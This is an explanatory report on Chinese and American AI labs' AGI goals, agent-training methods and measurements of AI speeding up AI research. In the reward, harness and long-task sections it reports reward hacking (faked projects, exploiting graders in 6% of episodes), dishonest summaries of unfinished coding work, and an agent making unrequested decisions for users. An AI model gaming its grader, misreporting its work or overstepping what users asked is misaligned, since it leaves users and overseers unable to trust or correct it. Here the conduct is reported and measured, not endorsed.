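Alibaba was still pursuing superintelligence, however. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reported from the same conference that Wu named recursive self-improvement as the path to it. The company also said that its planned Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 models were meant to complete longer tasks and move toward superintelligence. Alibaba reported in a press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), that one of its models had spent a month improving itself in automated cycles. This is better evidence of intent than a keynote because it describes work the company has done.

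The only firm date in these announcements is 2032, by which Alibaba aims to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centers. It could reach that target without approaching superintelligence, and with enough demand the data centers would make money either way. Alibaba is also spreading its efforts much more widely than DeepSeek. At the 2026 conference it presented models for video, music, speech, simultaneous interpreting and interactive virtual worlds, several of which Liang would consider distractions from AGI.

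### The AGI-Next summit

On January 10, 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. DeepSeek did not attend because, according to ChinaTalk, it was busy with a new model. The speakers spent much of their time on topics more immediate than AGI, such as programming tools, models' poor memory, the shortage of chips and the reluctance of Chinese businesses to pay for software.

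Tang said AGI needs sustained long-term investment and won't bring quick results. He said models still fell short of people in combining sight, sound and touch, in memory and continual learning, and in reflection and self-awareness. He thought machines could become self-aware, but acknowledged that other experts in the room disagreed. In his view, agents matter because of the length of the tasks they can complete. He said AI will have an occupation once it can finish long tasks on people's phones and computers, and only then can it move into the physical world.

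Like Liang, Tang puts robots after capable agents. They disagree about multimodality, which Tang named as a key priority for 2026 because an agent that works on a phone or a computer has to take in what is on the screen, and much of that isn't text. Tang also wanted machines to teach themselves, and Zhipu has since made self-training part of its plans.

Lin had a more unusual idea of AGI. He said that what people call AGI is really about solving long-tail problems, the huge number of problems that each affect very few people. For example, someone with a rare software fault might find nobody who can fix it. An AI that fixed it would show the generality Lin had in mind, even if it was no better than a good engineer at common faults. This test is more modest than matching people at all mental work, but it is hard to score because by definition there is no standard list of such problems. Lin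 also said that "the model is the agent, and the agent is the product", so for him improving a model and building a product were nearly the same job.

Lin has since left Alibaba. 叶 (2026), in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*, reported that Liu Dayiheng had taken charge of the Qwen language models about six months after Lin left. Lin's remarks are good evidence of how the team's leader thought in January 2026, but Wu's speeches are better evidence of what Alibaba intends now.

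Yang made the most emotional case for AGI by quoting a response from Moonshot's own model, Kimi, to the effect that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization. The rest of his talk was technical. He wanted models to learn more from each piece of training data and to handle the long contexts that agents build up, and he expected the combination to produce better agents. He also said that future models would need more "taste", since two models' answers, unlike two units of electricity, are not interchangeable. In the leaked remarks, Liang said that AI already had enough taste and intuition but lacked continual learning.

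Yao described Tencent as a consumer company that should think about how to make AI more valuable to its users, and he did not set AGI as its goal. He thought many users needed a model with context about their lives more than they needed a stronger one. He also wanted Tencent to use agents internally first, suggesting that a company with 100,000 employees can gather data from real work, while a start-up has to buy much of its data from a few suppliers. He thought developers could improve agents for businesses without radical new ideas, by continuing to make models larger and training them carefully on real tasks.

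Yao also said that researchers in China prefer safe problems. In his view, they confidently take on pretraining, which is difficult but proven, and struggle when asked to explore continual learning, because nobody knows how to do it or whether it can be done. If he is right, Liang's next step for DeepSeek is the sort of problem that Chinese laboratories have struggled with. Yao made a partial exception for DeepSeek, which he praised for caring less than others about benchmark scores and more about the right thing to do.

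The panel's moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI within three to five years. Yao thought the probability was quite high. Lin put it at 20% and called even that very optimistic. Neither answer sounds meant to impress investors. Lin gave his reluctantly, remarking that speakers at such an event weren't supposed to pour cold water on everything.

### ByteDance and MiniMax

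ByteDance says that its AI research division, Seed, is looking for new approaches to general intelligence. In January 2025 it began Seed Edge, a program for AGI research that is too uncertain or too slow for normal product schedules. Such a program is better evidence of interest in AGI than a slogan, though ByteDance can afford it without making AGI its main goal. The company also makes agents for ordinary office work. 北京商报 reported that its Doubao Office competes with Tencent's WorkBuddy and Alibaba's Qwen Office, which opened for public testing in August 2026.

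MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, says it aims to advance AI toward AGI under the motto "Intelligence with Everyone". It designed its M2 language model for coding and agents. It has also put a lot of work into video generation, so evidently it either disagrees with Liang's view that video is off the path to AGI or doesn't want to give up its video customers.

### "Smart enough to do human work"

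Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", without implying that it would be conscious or godlike, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. These findings come from conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so they summarize how people in the industry talk but can't show how many laboratories would agree.

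OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the work it can do, but sets a higher standard by requiring AGI to outperform people. If Graylin and colleagues are right, American and Chinese laboratories differ more in how much importance they attach to reaching AGI. Amodei writes about powerful AI as a turning point in history. A laboratory that sees AGI as very capable labor might welcome it as it would a large improvement in factory robots, and would have less reason to organize the whole company around getting there first.

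DeepSeek is the clearest exception. Liang told investors that any work off the main path to AGI could wait, so AGI takes priority over the company's other goals. Tencent fits the description much better, as does most of Alibaba's business, although Wu's speeches go well beyond it.

Some observers go further and say Chinese laboratories believe in AGI but less in superintelligence. Tang's talk partly supports this view. He suggested that combining a computer's storage, programming and search could produce "so-called superintelligence", which might exceed people "in certain areas". That is a weak sense of the word, since chess programs already exceed people in one area. Lin and Yao both expected gradual progress. Lin said even ChatGPT had felt like linear growth to people building large models, and Yao saw self-learning as a slow change that had already started.

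Researchers who expect gradual progress can still expect it to lead to superintelligence. Yao recalled opening his talks in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023 with a slide stating that autonomous learning was the most important part of superintelligence. Liang's leaked remarks never mention superintelligence, but his roadmap includes a model that can develop more advanced models by itself, which is how many American researchers expect superintelligence to arrive. Wu openly names superintelligence as the goal. Chinese laboratories talk about superintelligence less than American ones do, but the two with the most explicit roadmaps are both planning for self-improving AI.

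### Goals in both countries

The table compares what the twelve laboratories have said. "None" means that the statements described here include no date for the goal.

| Laboratory | Stated goal | Role of agents | Date | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher; "personal AGI" | Do research and earn revenue | March 2028 for the researcher; none for AGI | Public company targets |
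| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Write the company's code and earn revenue | Forecast, most recently about mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Government submission; chief executive's essays |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Improve Google's own algorithms; serve customers | Personal forecasts only | Leaders' public remarks |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Personal assistants | None | Chief executive's public letter |
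| xAI | AGI | Reproduce the work of a software company | No firm date | Musk's remarks |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Current step, with coding agents first | None | Hiring notice and press report for the goal; unauthenticated leak for the roadmap |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence | Current stage; a product for cloud customers | None; 2032 for data centers | Chief executive's speeches; press release |
| Zhipu | AGI | Complete long tasks, then move into the physical world | None | Translated summit transcript |
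| Moonshot | AGI | Main reason for building long-context models | None | Translated summary of a summit talk |
| Tencent | More useful AI for its users | Help consumers and Tencent's own staff | None | Translated summit transcript |
| ByteDance | General intelligence | Office and consumer products | None | Company's description of its research; products |
| MiniMax | AGI | Coding and other work for customers | None | Company's description of its aims; products |

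## How laboratories train a model to act as an agent

The laboratories disagree about where agents will lead, but those that publish their methods train agents in much the same way. They pretrain a model on text and code, extend the amount of text it can process at once, and fine-tune it on examples of completed tasks. They then let it attempt tasks and reward it when its work passes automatic checks. Finally, they connect it to a harness, the software that lets it use tools. The best public accounts are Chinese technical reports such as Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) and Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026), which describe data volumes, formulas and failed experiments in more detail than American laboratories usually give.

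### Pretraining

During pretraining on text, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Both K2 and GLM-5 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. This makes it cheaper to run an agent that may call its model hundreds of times.

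High-quality text is limited, so Moonshot tried to get more out of each token. In one experiment, an early version of K2 answered 23.8% of the questions on a factual quiz correctly after training on the original text ten times, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rephrased versions.

Moonshot also used Muon, an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights). Most of the weights are in large matrices, and an ordinary update tends to change a matrix strongly in a few directions and barely at all in the others. Muon evens out the update across directions, so weaker signals in the data still have an effect. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, credited Muon with doubling what the model learned per token, according to ChinaTalk.

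But Muon made training unstable by inflating the scores used in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. For each token, an attention head (one of many units working in parallel) computes a query vector *q* and a key vector *k*. The score between two tokens is *q*·*k*/√*d*, where *q* comes from one token, *k* comes from the other, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function exponentiates the scores to turn them into weights, so a token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. In a test with a 53-billion-parameter model, Muon drove the highest scores above 1,000. Scores that high usually cause sudden jumps in the model's error, and sometimes training never recovers.

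Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the highest score *S* in each head after every update. If *S* exceeds a limit τ, which Moonshot set at 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. In the simplest case, it multiplies both sets by √(τ/*S*). If a head's highest score is 400, τ/*S* is 1/4, so QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, and the same inputs then produce a score of 100. About 30% of the way through K2's training, the highest scores settled below the limit without further clipping, and Moonshot reported no jumps in error during the whole run.

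*Motif 3* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes using QK-Clip with Muon for the same reason. Zhipu found that it did not need clipping if it applied Muon to each attention head separately, and Moonshot later adopted a per-head version of Muon for Kimi K3.

Stable pretraining gave Moonshot a strong base model, but pretraining data contains few records of anyone using tools step by step. K2 needed further training before it could sustain 200 to 300 tool calls.

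### Long context

An agent's prompt grows with every tool call, so the model has to handle long contexts. Zhipu began training GLM-5 on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, then extended them to 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000. Much of the added material came from software projects. Zhipu collected about 10 million pairs of reported problems and proposed fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and joined each pair to the relevant files. Moonshot extended K3's context from 8,000 tokens to a million in four stages, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the model.

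Long prompts require a lot of computation because standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. GLM-5 uses a method from DeepSeek that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and ignores the rest, which cuts attention computation on long texts by a third to a half. K3 uses a different method in 69 of its 93 attention layers. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that these layers compress everything so far into a fixed-size matrix, where older material fades as new material arrives. The other 24 layers keep a record of every token so that K3 can still retrieve exact text from much earlier in the prompt.

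A longer context doesn't always give better results. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, with its full million-token window and 91.2 when the harness condensed the history after 300,000 tokens.

### Fine-tuning on example runs

To teach K2 to use tools, Moonshot generated examples of tool use. It gathered more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, used AI to invent over 20,000 more, and created thousands of simulated agents with different combinations of them. Each agent received tasks with written criteria for success. One model simulated the user, and another program simulated the tools, sometimes making them fail partway. For example, a simulated airline tool might change a passenger's flight but lose the seat reservation. Another model judged the results, and Moonshot trained K2 only on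 the runs that met the criteria. For programming, it also used real software, because a simulator can get the behavior of code wrong.

Zhipu deliberately kept some mistakes in GLM-5's training examples. If an agent edited the wrong file and undid the edit after a test failed, the example included the whole sequence. But Zhipu excluded the bad edit from the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model learned to undo such an edit without learning to make it.

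### Reinforcement learning in software environments

Zhipu combined reasoning, coding and agent skills in GLM-4.5 because real programming needs all three. It trained the agent skills partly by rewarding final results and partly by training the model repeatedly on its own output. After releasing the model, Zhipu found that examples couldn't teach a model everything.

Users then gave GLM-4.5 a single prompt to create *Plants vs. Zombies*, a game in which players defend a lawn. The program needed an interface, a choice of plants, advancing zombies, scoring and the logic connecting them. According to Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, the result was full of bugs. Code for a game like this can look correct line by line and still fail when it runs. For example, the plants might fire but the zombies never lose health.

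Tang said Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and more examples for fine-tuning. He cited better scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, but gave no before-and-after result for the game. By the time of GLM-5, the company had more than 10,000 software engineering environments, along with command-line tasks and difficult web searches.

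A typical environment contains a software project with a bug, a description of it, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run code without damaging anything else. Moonshot could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once when it trained K2.

Training then compares several attempts at the same task. In its reasoning stage, GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each problem. Attempt *i* earned a reward *R*<sub>i</sub> of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training gave it this score, called its advantage:

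*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

If 8 of the 32 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. Laboratories therefore look for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. For mathematics and science, Zhipu chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro could solve.

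Moonshot greatly expanded this stage for K3. codepointer reports that training and evaluation used about 51 million sandboxes. A sandbox can be idle 98% of the time, waiting for the model's next step, so Moonshot built software that pauses sandboxes and resumes them in a fraction of a second. It also gave each agent a full virtual machine, because agents had crashed the lighter sandboxes it tried first.

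Teaching a model one skill after another can weaken the skills it learned earlier. In the last stage of GLM-5's training, Zhipu uses saved versions from earlier stages as teachers to restore what the model has lost. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, for general, agent and coding tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled all nine into one model. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process with five specialties at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, so the method has spread beyond the best-known laboratories.

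The main weakness of automatic rewards is that a model can learn to pass the check without doing the job. Moonshot asked K3 to write fast code for GPUs and penalized it for shortcuts such as saving old results or calculating less precisely. It also gave no reward for web projects that K3 faked. Rules like these stop only the forms of cheating that the developer has thought of.

### The harness

A model trained with only one harness can also perform worse with others. Moonshot trained K3 with varied tools, instructions and ways of managing memory, using a system that can imitate Claude Code and Codex as well as Moonshot's own Kimi Code. This seems to have worked on at least one programming test, DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simpler harness from outside the company.

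K3 also depends on its harness to resend all its earlier reasoning with each prompt. Moonshot AI warns that the model's output may become very unstable if some of that reasoning is missing or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. The company also warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions for its user when a request is ambiguous. It attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. Continuing without asking is useful in a 48-hour run, such as one in which K3 designed a small chip, but risky when the agent should check with the user.

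A harness can also run several agents at once. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model divides a complicated task into parts and assigns them to agents that work in parallel.

### What American laboratories disclose

American laboratories name the same ingredients but give far fewer figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. An OpenAI vice president said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs to train the model, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

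American and Chinese laboratories probably use similar methods. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the largest gains over the previous Opus model came in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, the same skills that Chinese laboratories train in their environments. Chinese developers also copy features of American agents. Zhipu credits Anthropic with introducing reasoning between tool calls, and Moonshot took its method of condensing long histories from Claude's documentation. But none of this shows how many environments Anthropic or OpenAI use, or how they design the rewards.

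System cards are more informative about the side effects of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model reasoning about how it will be graded. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's card for Fable 5, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, the model showed unspoken awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and exploited the grader in 6%. If those figures are right, a rising reward partly reflects how well the model understands the way it is graded.

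### Why long tasks fail

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*<sup>n</sup>. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. K2 can make 300 tool calls, but that doesn't mean it usually finishes a job of that length correctly. At 99% per call, it would succeed only about 5% of the time.

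Real agents do better than this if they can repair mistakes. If an agent makes an error with probability *e* at each step, and notices and fixes a fraction *r* of its errors, its chance of succeeding at a task of *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))<sup>n</sup>.

| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 5% |
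| 1% | Half | 61% | 22% |
| 1% | Nine in ten | 90% | 74% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 74% |

An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. This is why Moonshot makes its simulated tools fail sometimes and Zhipu leaves mistakes in its training examples, so that their models learn to recover from errors.

A reliable test at the end also helps, because an agent that fails can start again. An agent that succeeds on 37% of attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five, though at up to five times the cost.

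The formula leaves out that repairs take extra steps and that an agent can't take back an email or a payment. It also leaves out that errors aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands a request at step 3 may do the next 97 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. If it misunderstands the request the same way each time, five attempts are no better than one.

People can also repair errors, but only if the agent reports them. Digital Applied gives figures from a test in which Claude models summarized a coding session that had left tests failing and features unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, and Fable 5 only 4.6%. The lower rate makes the agent much more useful to a supervisor, even if its code is no better.

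### Continual learning

Without continual learning, an agent can repeat a mistake it has already fixed, because its work doesn't change its weights. Liang's reported comparison of agents with an accounts clerk refers to this shortcoming. The shortcoming matters less for work that a company would give to a contractor, who can do a good job from a thorough brief.

Developers could update an agent's weights after every job so that it learns from experience, but each update can damage older skills, as happens between stages of ordinary training. Zhipu repairs that damage with a separate round of training, which would be expensive to repeat for every customer every day. A business would also have to decide which experiences to make permanent, because an agent that learned from every correction would learn from the mistaken ones too.

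Developers are trying several approaches:

- **Longer context.** A million tokens can hold weeks of work for some jobs. If an agent adds 50,000 tokens of useful history each day, it fills K3's window in 20 working days.
- **Memory.** Saved notes already carry some facts from one session to the next. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang said that the results of work on memory were often disappointing, because the model recalls past events without seeming any smarter for it.
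- **Frequent retraining.** Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Cursor, a coding tool, was retraining its models every few hours on recent user data. This improves the product for everyone, but it doesn't give each customer an agent that knows their business.
- **New architectures.** Tang wanted Zhipu to combine long context, better compression of knowledge and continual learning, and expected a breakthrough somewhere in the field during 2026. Lin thought human-like memory would take at least another year.

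K3's fixed-size matrix updates with every token and discards what no longer matters, but only within a single session. The model's weights stay the same, so this isn't continual learning.

Yao argued that the problem was partly a matter of definition. A chatbot that adapts to its user, a coding agent that gets to know a company's software and an AI that teaches itself chemistry are all learning, but they need different data and rewards. He also asked what result would convince people that a system had learned by itself, and suggested a profitable trading system or a new scientific discovery. Neither would be conclusive, because a model with fixed weights might produce either. A better test would be to give an agent the same kind of job for a month and measure whether it needed less help at the end.

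Liang reportedly sees continual learning as a necessary step toward AGI, but OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't mention it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to Fast Company Middle East.

### Who pays for agents

Chinese executives at AGI-Next warned that chatbots were reaching their limits and called for a shift to agents, according to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). But they doubted that Chinese businesses would pay for agents.

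Yao said many Americans would pay $200 a month for the strongest model even when a weaker one cost $20 or $50. He imagined an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. The strong model completes eight or nine of them and the weak one five or six. The employee doesn't know in advance which tasks the weak model will get wrong, so they have to check everything.

On Yao's figures, the more expensive model is worth its price. Assuming 250 working days a year, each task costs the employer $80 in salary, so a model that completes three more tasks a day covers the difference in price on its first day. Lower wages can't fully explain why Chinese companies are more reluctant to buy it, because the better model would still pay for itself in about a week for an employee who earns a tenth as much. Yao blamed a weaker willingness to pay and a less supportive business culture. Yang Qiang,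 a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, named similar obstacles but expected the Chinese business market to catch up quickly. He recommended learning from Palantir, an American company that adapts general software to each client's work.

Yao concluded that Chinese companies building coding agents have to break into foreign markets. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance still offer office agents to customers at home, but price gives Chinese companies an advantage abroad. Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while the newsletter Natural20 lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 and $50.

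If Yao is right that businesses want the strongest model, a 70% discount won't win over customers who have to check the work themselves. Moonshot also admits that K3 is noticeably less pleasant to use than the best American models. The discount is worth more where software can check the result. If both models use the same number of tokens, three runs of K3 cost slightly less than one run of Fable 5. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 94% of the time.

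## How AI is used to speed up AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu all use their own agents to help build their next models. If each new model is better at AI research than the last, AI development could speed up without the laboratories hiring more people. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect agents to bring AGI or powerful AI closer largely by speeding up AI research.

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to be better at repairing databases. One turn of the loop might go like this:

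1. An agent writes several hundred practice tasks, each with a broken database and a test that passes once the database works.
2. Another agent writes the training code, starts a small trial run and watches for crashes.
3. A researcher compares the trial with earlier ones and decides whether the tasks deserve a place in the main training run.
4. The laboratory trains the next model, which repairs databases better and also writes better practice tasks.
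5. In the following round, the researcher lets agents do more of the work, perhaps including the comparison.

AI agents already do some of the work of developing new models. Zhipu used specialized agents to create simulated workstations and programming challenges for training its GLM-5.3 model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). But choosing what to put in the main training run takes judgment, and the run itself takes weeks or months of computing, so agents that write code quickly don't necessarily produce better models sooner.

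### OpenAI's measurements

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. That is about 25 hours of agent time, roughly as if each researcher kept one agent running around the clock. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

OpenAI published an update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. By then agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This may not be the same measure as the September figure, which divides by human labor rather than by the number of researchers. The median researcher's daily AI use also rose about fourfold from August to October, to $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is about two doublings in two months, which matches the growth rate Emberson found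 in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

OpenAI estimates how often the agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge records of their work, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably need. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. The September analysis, which used similar categories, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This would overstate the agents' success rate if uncertain outcomes tend to be failures.

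Researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a researcher gave an agent equal numbers of both, it would succeed 52% of the time. If the researcher learned to give it four monitoring tasks for every coding task, its success rate would rise to 68%, even though the model was no better. Learning to delegate well helps OpenAI, but the company can make that gain only once, and the loop depends on gains that continue from model to model.

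The most direct evidence that agents have improved a new model comes from OpenAI's interviews with its staff. The staff said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, an agent contributed to the new model's design as well as its code. They also criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

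In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer is better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because attendance had fallen, which is a more modest sign that agents are useful. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents were especially good at this kind of troubleshooting.

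### Anthropic's measurements

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company introduced Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not quality.

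In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate accurately how much AI helps them.

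Anthropic has also tested separate parts of the research process:

- **Making code faster.** The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make it run faster without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.
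- **Running a project.** Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. On a scale from 0% (the weak model's own performance) to 100% (the strong model trained on correct answers), two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.
- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In November 2025 the best model had managed 51%.

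For the last test, Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often spot a researcher's mistake, but it doesn't yet have better overall judgment than the researchers. In the supervision project, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

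In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring the share of AI research that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. For example, Claude might diagnose a broken data pipeline, repair and test it, and then ask an engineer whether to put the repair into use. Anthropic weights each task by human working time, and some of the ratings come from Claude. The estimate doesn't show how much faster research is going, because an agent that leads a quarter of the work can still spend much of its time waiting for human approval.

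### METR's outside assessment

METR had more access to Anthropic's internal data than outsiders usually get. A small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and included models that Anthropic hadn't released. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

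The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but this understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

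*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also summarizes METR's findings on the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have advanced without Claude.

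METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

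There is still good reason to take the estimate seriously. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Confirmation bias would probably have led to a lower estimate.

METR's estimate is also close to Anthropic's private one. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a separate review of that document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's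 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Besides benchmarks with clear answers, progress can be measured by pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's in December. Loss is useful for comparing pretraining over time, but it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what they need to act as agents. A laboratory could therefore build much better agents without any change in its loss trend.

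### Zhipu's infrastructure agent

In the clearest Chinese example, Zhipu said in September 2026 that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had helped prepare a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to serve users on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* that the model was handling all its production traffic two weeks after its first run on these chips. Throughput, the amount of work the system completes in a given time, rose 3.2 times.

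The job was hard partly because the chips have limited memory and slow connections, and their software is still immature. An agent working on such a system often gets too little information to find a fault. For example, an agent that sees throughput drop by 20% can tell that something is wrong but not which of the system's many layers is responsible. An experienced engineer would know when to look at a timeline of the program's activity, test one component alone, or compare the outputs of two versions.

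Zhipu's engineers built these methods into the tools they gave the agent, and called the result "dense feedback". The agent could check whether a calculation was correct, see where the system spent its time, and test whether a proposed change helped. Zhipu concluded that feedback works best when it concerns the specific problem, arrives quickly and can be confirmed by experiment. Too many general logs can make it harder for an agent to decide what to do next.

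One fault involved moving the model's saved record of a prompt between machines. This transfer should have happened in the background, but in some cases it added more than 30% to the running time. The agent traced the problem from Python code into the C++ code beneath it, where it found that the program was holding a lock that allows only one thread to run Python code at a time, which blocked the transfer. Once the code released the lock at the right point, the extra time fell below 1%.

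The agent also found a rounding error that grew as prompts got longer, and the open-source project Flash Linear Attention accepted the fix. In another program, it found that the chips were repeating the same calculation four times, and its rewritten version ran 1.71 times as fast. These repairs are better evidence of the agent's skill than the overall throughput figure, which also reflects gains from techniques such as storing some numbers at lower precision.

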